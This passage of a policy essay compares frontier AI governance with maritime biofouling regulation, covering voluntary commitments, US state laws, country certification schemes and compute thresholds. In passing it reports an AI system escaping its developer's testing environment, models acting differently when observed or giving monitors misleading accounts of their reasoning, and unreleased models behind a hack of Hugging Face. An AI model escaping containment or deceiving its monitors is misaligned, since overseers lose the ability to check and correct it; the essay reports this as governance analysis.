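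The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November 2026, deals more directly with frontier AI but is voluntary. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It is less specific than the Seoul commitments, which had a deadline and asked each company to set thresholds, so two and a half years of international meetings have not made the voluntary standard any firmer.

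Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework need not be a treaty. A general statement by November 2027 is quite possible, but a treaty by then would be exceptional. The ballast water treaty took six years to draft and the ship recycling treaty took four. The two nuclear treaties of 1986 were drafted quickly, but they followed a disaster and imposed light duties.

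So far, voluntary standards for frontier AI have begun to become law in a few US states, but hardly at all internationally. Biofouling is in one sense the reverse, because the IMO has a mandate to write a treaty while many countries still have no binding rules of their own.

### How promises became law

The easiest route to trace is copying, in which developers worked out what a safety framework should contain and legislators then made a similar document compulsory. Complying took little extra work for companies that already had one. While several state bills were under debate, Anthropic published a model transparency framework for legislators to use. This resembles how Norway drafted treaty requirements from the IMO's biofouling guidelines.

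But the Seoul commitments didn't necessarily cause the laws. State senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it already required a written safety protocol. CSIS thinks the rules developed together because the same companies, experts and campaign groups worked on all of them. For instance, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. California might well have passed a similar law without Seoul, although company policies such as Anthropic's probably made its contents easier to agree on.

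The role of evidence that companies had fallen short is less certain. The low ratings support the case for binding rules, as CSIS argues, but CSIS doesn't show that they changed any legislator's vote. Incidents have had a more visible effect. Mythos led to the June order, and one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Still, an alarming incident doesn't guarantee a binding rule, since the first federal response to Mythos was a voluntary scheme.

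Voluntary standards could also gain legal force through the courts. To decide whether a company was negligent, courts often look at what others in its industry do. If most developers test for dangerous capabilities, a court could treat a company that skipped the tests as careless, even where no statute requires them. Wildeford regards this as an important reason to value voluntary commitments, but gives only hypothetical examples.

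### Whether differing state laws lead to a stronger rule

Differing state rules have increased demand for a single US rule, much as differing port rules made shipowners more willing to accept a biofouling treaty. According to CSIS, state bills tend to settle on the weaker version. After California passed a law based mainly on disclosure, New York's bill and the pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. This fits the worry that an early, modest standard can become the most that later rules require.

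Illinois is the main evidence against this, since it passed an audit requirement after California and New York had dropped theirs. The federal proposals have also become more demanding. The ban that Congress considered in 2025 would have removed many state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. A year later, the FRONTIER Act offered independent audits in return for a national standard, and senators were discussing a power to block releases. Supporters of the state laws had more to bargain with because there were now laws for Congress to override. The incidents of 2026 must also have contributed to the stronger federal proposals.

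On balance, the differing state laws seem to have made federal proposals stricter. But that pressure came from states trying stricter rules, which a federal override would prevent. If Congress chose a weak common rule, Illinois could lose its audits and no other state could test a duty to withhold dangerous models.

The timing of an override matters as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on other steps that the blueprint doesn't set out. If a three-year override began before those steps were complete, developers could temporarily have fewer enforceable duties than they have now. US shipping law handles this better by keeping California's stricter biofouling rules in force until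 the Coast Guard has finished the national ones.

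## Does frontier AI resemble shipping?

The fifth premise is that frontier AI resembles shipping in the respects that matter. The two are alike in some ways, such as companies' interest in the same rules everywhere. They differ most in inspection and enforcement. A ship has to enter ports, where officials can inspect it and turn it away, but a developer can train and use an AI model without it ever passing through a similar checkpoint.

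| Feature | Shipping | Frontier AI | Favours the analogy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | Many owners, able to choose their flag | Few developers, mostly in two countries | Partly |
| What an inspector can see | Growth on the hull, a record book | Little without the company's help | No |
| Where a government can refuse access | Ports | Markets, chip supplies and data centres | Partly |
| Industry's interest in uniform rules | Strong | Strong | Yes |
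| Rivalry between states | Usually manageable | Intense, with military stakes | No |
| Speed of technical change | Slow | Very fast | No |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Often not | Often not | Yes, but it is a reason not to wait |

### Firms, inspectors and governments

BIMCO's survey figures imply a world fleet of about 56,000 merchant ships above 1,000 gross tonnage. Their owners can choose among many registers, but those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together held more than 46 per cent of the fleet's carrying capacity in January 2024, according to Legal Service India.

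Very few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are in the United States or China, so a single California statute can reach much of the industry. Having so few developers makes it easier to regulate them through national law, but not through a treaty. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, but either government could defeat it by staying out, whereas the ballast water treaty met its conditions for entry into force without Panama.

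An inspector can see much less of an AI company than of a ship. Because outsiders can't see what happens inside these companies, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own risk assessors have. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power and an independent auditor to verify the figures, much as an inspector checks a ship's record book. But computing power is only an indirect sign of what a model can do, just as fuel use is an indirect sign of fouling and doesn't reveal barnacles in a sea chest.

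Testing the model is more direct, but it is getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. Some models may also behave differently under observation, whereas barnacles on a hull don't change when a diver inspects them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with internal tests who say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give their monitors a misleading account of it.

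Frontier AI most resembles shipping in its companies' interest in uniform rules. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) names compatible national rules as one of three goals for international AI governance, and shipowners want a biofouling treaty for much the same reason. But shipowners also save fuel by cleaning their hulls, whereas a developer that spends another month on safety tests may simply lose a month to its rivals. AI companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that turns the public against all of them, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power, but each company gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

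Shipping continued to function during the Cold War despite rivalry between states. According to the Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025), ships could call at ports whatever the politics of the port or flag State, and IMO members kept adopting conventions. Safer tankers probably gave neither side much of an advantage. The stalled climate rules show that cooperation is harder when large economic interests are at stake, and governments also see AI as a source of military power.

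Governments often exempt military uses from AI rules altogether. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such exemptions across its sample, including in the EU's AI Act. IMO environmental treaties also exempt warships, but warships and container ships are separate vessels. A government could use the same AI model for office work and military planning, so exempting the military use may weaken the rules for the office use.

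Harm can be permanent in both fields, since nobody can remove established mussels from a lake system or recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. This makes the staged approach less attractive, because some of the harm done during the voluntary stage will outlast it. The possible harm from AI is also much greater than from biofouling. Dozens of leading AI scientists have signed a statement that treats human extinction as one of the risks.

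### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that AI governance can learn from shipping. It proposes an enforcement system modelled on the IMO, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that meet them. To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Countries without that capacity could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

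In the version Trager and colleagues sketch for frontier AI, national regulators would license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres that supply the computing power. Their examples of where licensing might start are models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A developer would have to describe a model to the regulator before training it, and a data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

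Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, from a stronger one that makes them a condition of certification. Under the stronger version, a country that breaks the rules would be punished unless governments acted together to prevent it, whereas punishment usually requires them to act together.

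Suppose a certified country lets one developer skip the required tests. The organisation withdraws the country's certificate, and every AI company there loses access to certified markets. The careful companies have a strong reason to press their government to deal with the careless one. Aviation works similarly. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and if a country falls short, the United States can ban all of that country's airlines from flying to the US.

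Trager and colleagues point to the record of the earlier bodies. By 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. These figures are encouraging but don't show how much the audits contributed. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure money laundering reliably.

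#### What would stand in for the port

States would enforce AI rules mainly by controlling access to their markets, as they enforce shipping rules by controlling access to their ports. This is a weaker form of control, because the model that wrote the software in an imported car isn't visible to a customs officer the way a ship is. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. They suggest that regulators rely on each other's certificates instead of tracing every product themselves. That could work if most large markets joined, but it would leave a gap wherever a product passed through a country that had not joined.

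Chips are a better substitute for the port. Each chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. But a government can stop a ship on every visit, whereas chips keep working after delivery. Trager and colleagues are also unsure whether future advances will require the newest chips.

Data centres are a third possibility. A government can claim authority over a data centre because it is on its territory or because its operator is based there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that these can be two different countries. Such a data centre is like a ship with two flag States. This might give either government the chance to act, or lead each to leave the job to the other.

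#### Objections to the proposal

The great powers may never agree to such a regime. Trager and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, add that a few major countries could start without the rest. A small group would be quicker to form, but its market would have to be large enough that companies would be hurt by losing access to it. If the United States or China stayed outside, its companies would still have a huge home market.

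Governments may also fear that foreign inspectors would learn their companies' secrets. The proposal addresses this concern fairly well by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator. Some risk remains, because the people who write the standards need to know what the latest models can do and how developers build them.

Another objection is that the shipping system, with its weak flag States, is a poor model. Global Maritime Forum's *Strengthening maritime governance* notes that governments often face few consequences for failing to enforce the rules. Certification is meant to create those consequences. Moving a large data centre would also be harder than re-registering a ship, although a developer could rent computing power in another country.

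Even if all this worked, the proposal would support only part of the fifth premise, because it copies how shipping rules are enforced, not the order in which the IMO writes them. Harack lists as an advantage that no treaty is needed, since national trade laws would make the standards binding. New Zealand has already done something similar by turning ships away under its own biofouling rules. Voluntary AI standards could therefore become binding without a long wait for ratification, but several large countries would first have to agree on the standards and pass the trade laws.

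### A model that never leaves and a model that anyone can have

Port inspections work because ships pass from one country's jurisdiction into another's. Some AI models never leave the jurisdiction they start in, while others can be copied across borders so easily that nobody can prevent it.

| | Model used only by its developer | Model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| The ship | The model and the data centre that runs it | Every copy |
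| The flag | The country where the developer and data centre are based | The developer's country until release, then each user's |
| The port | None for the model itself | The download site, but only before people have copied the file |

The first case already matters. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An import ban can't reach a model that a company doesn't export. The company might use the model to design a medicine or write software for sale abroad, but to ban those products, the importing country would have to find out how the company made them.

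That leaves the home government as the only effective regulator, like a flag State with no port State to back it up. Under the certification proposal, the developer would at least need a licence before training the model, so keeping it private would not avoid the rules. But if the home government ignored its duty, other countries could respond only by restricting the company's other products or its supply of chips, which they might hesitate to do to a powerful ally.

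A ship that stays in its home waters can't carry mussels to another continent, but an AI model used only inside the company that built it may still have access to the internet. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

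The second case fails for the opposite reason. Before release, the developer is the model's only owner, and the developer's home government can regulate it. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can modify the model and run it in another country. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, as Trager and colleagues note, so most users would fall below any reasonable threshold for licensing data centres. A government could order a download site to remove the model, but this would have little effect once other people had shared it.

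A downloadable model is more like a mussel on a ship's hull than the ship itself, because regulators have a chance to act before it spreads but very little chance afterwards. Downloadable models have one advantage over internal ones, which is that outside researchers can examine them without asking permission. If those researchers find something dangerous, however, they can only warn people.

A rule for either kind of model has to apply before release, and preferably before training. Port State control is not a precedent for that. The nearest maritime equivalent is the survey of a new ship before it enters service, which depends on the flag State.

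### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A fouling rating should mean much the same in 2045 as it does now, but a limit based on computing power could lose its meaning before a treaty containing it is finished. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so reaching a given level of capability takes less and less computation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given capability. It combines the results of 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and models it as C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates k at 0.168 and finds that b had been rising by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation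 needed for a fixed score therefore falls about sixfold each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The eight governments that proposed the biofouling treaty allowed four years for drafting it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 6⁴, or 1,296, over that period. A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 8 × 10²² at the end. If the first training run cost $100 million, the later one would cost about $77,000 at the same price per operation.

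| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after four years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 8 × 10²² | 15 months |
| 9 times | 2 × 10²² | 13 months |

The true rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall in required compute each year. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms, their central estimate was a ninefold fall. They also assumed that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help much less in small runs. The real requirement after four years could therefore be well above 8 × 10²². If the trend continued for another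 seven years, the shortest wait for a comparable maritime treaty to enter into force, the requirement would fall to about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is hardly believable. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold of 10²⁶ would be about 80 times too high by the end of the drafting period.

Such a threshold would still cover the largest training runs, so it might suit a law meant only for the largest models at any given time. But smaller developers could reach the same capability without being covered, which makes the threshold unsuitable for a law against a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

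Some leading models may already fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish also said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ since June, though it expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors. At the central rate, this tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

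David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, but McCandlish's disclosure four days later shows that this is too high for some of them. The concern about cost is still reasonable, and it will grow if the threshold has to keep falling. A law could reserve its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, as California's does, but a small company's model may be just as dangerous.

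More efficient training also makes data centres harder to monitor. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform*, an AI forum post, that McCandlish's figures are bad news for any international agreement that depends on watching large computing clusters. A reply notes that the disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful may have needed more computing power. Even so, each year of progress adds to the number of data centres that inspectors would have to watch.

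#### Writing a rule that lasts

One answer is to put the goal in the law and the measurement in guidelines, as the IMO tries to do with goal-based standards. A treaty could require developers to show that a model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and leave the choice of tests to a technical body. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) make a similar distinction in *AI Certification*, where they recommend building certification around requirements that stay useful as AI changes, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria to keep up.

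A goal of this kind would not go out of date as a number does, but somebody still has to decide which models to test and whether they pass. If capabilities are becoming harder to measure, a developer and a regulator could disagree about the result even if both act in good faith. This is less of a problem in shipping, because shipowners know which ships they own and can usually tell when a hull is fouled.

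The other answer is to revise the threshold on a schedule. Trager and colleagues expected their example threshold of 10²⁴ to change as algorithms improved. The IMO's fast amendment procedure would be too slow for this. The latest MARPOL amendments will take effect 16 months after adoption, and at the central rate the computation needed for a given capability would fall elevenfold in that time.

A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically by a factor of six each year. This would avoid repeated negotiations, but any error in that figure would compound. If the true factor was three, the threshold would be 16 times too low after four years and would cover many harmless models. If it was nine, the threshold would be five times too high. An expert body with the power to correct the figure every few months would do better, provided companies gave it the data.

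Regulators could also base limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that this measure doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Companies also rarely publish how well their models do on this measure.

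### Whether AI rules could harden sooner than shipping rules

Some of AI's differences from shipping could lead to a faster result. AI has few developers, and three US states passed laws within about two and a half years of the Seoul commitments. An advocate of starting with soft law could therefore argue that shipping is a pessimistic precedent, and that AI standards will become binding much faster than biofouling guidelines.

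History offers some support. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in late 1944, and that FATF also took shape quickly once France and the United States backed it. Neither had to wait for thousands of companies to gain experience with a guideline, as in shipping. Because so few countries host frontier developers, an AI agreement could likewise cover most of the industry soon after a handful of governments signed it.

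But ICAO dates from the end of World War II, when governments were unusually willing to create new institutions. Microsoft's review of international bodies suggests that formal treaties had better prospects then than now. Aviation also gave governments an immediate reason to agree, because their airlines needed permission to land in each other's countries. An AI developer can offer its model to foreign users over the internet without such an agreement.

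The fast progress so far has been on duties that companies had already accepted, mainly publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. Having few developers made it easier to write laws imposing these duties, but it may make stricter laws harder to pass. No single shipowner is vital to Panama, whereas a government that sees two or three AI companies as vital to its national power will be reluctant to hold them back.

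National disclosure rules for AI will probably keep hardening faster than biofouling rules did. An international limit on what developers may build or release is much less certain, and the speed of the state laws doesn't make it more likely. If such a limit did come quickly, it would probably be because of a frightening incident or a bargain between the United States and China, whereas biofouling guidelines began to harden without either.
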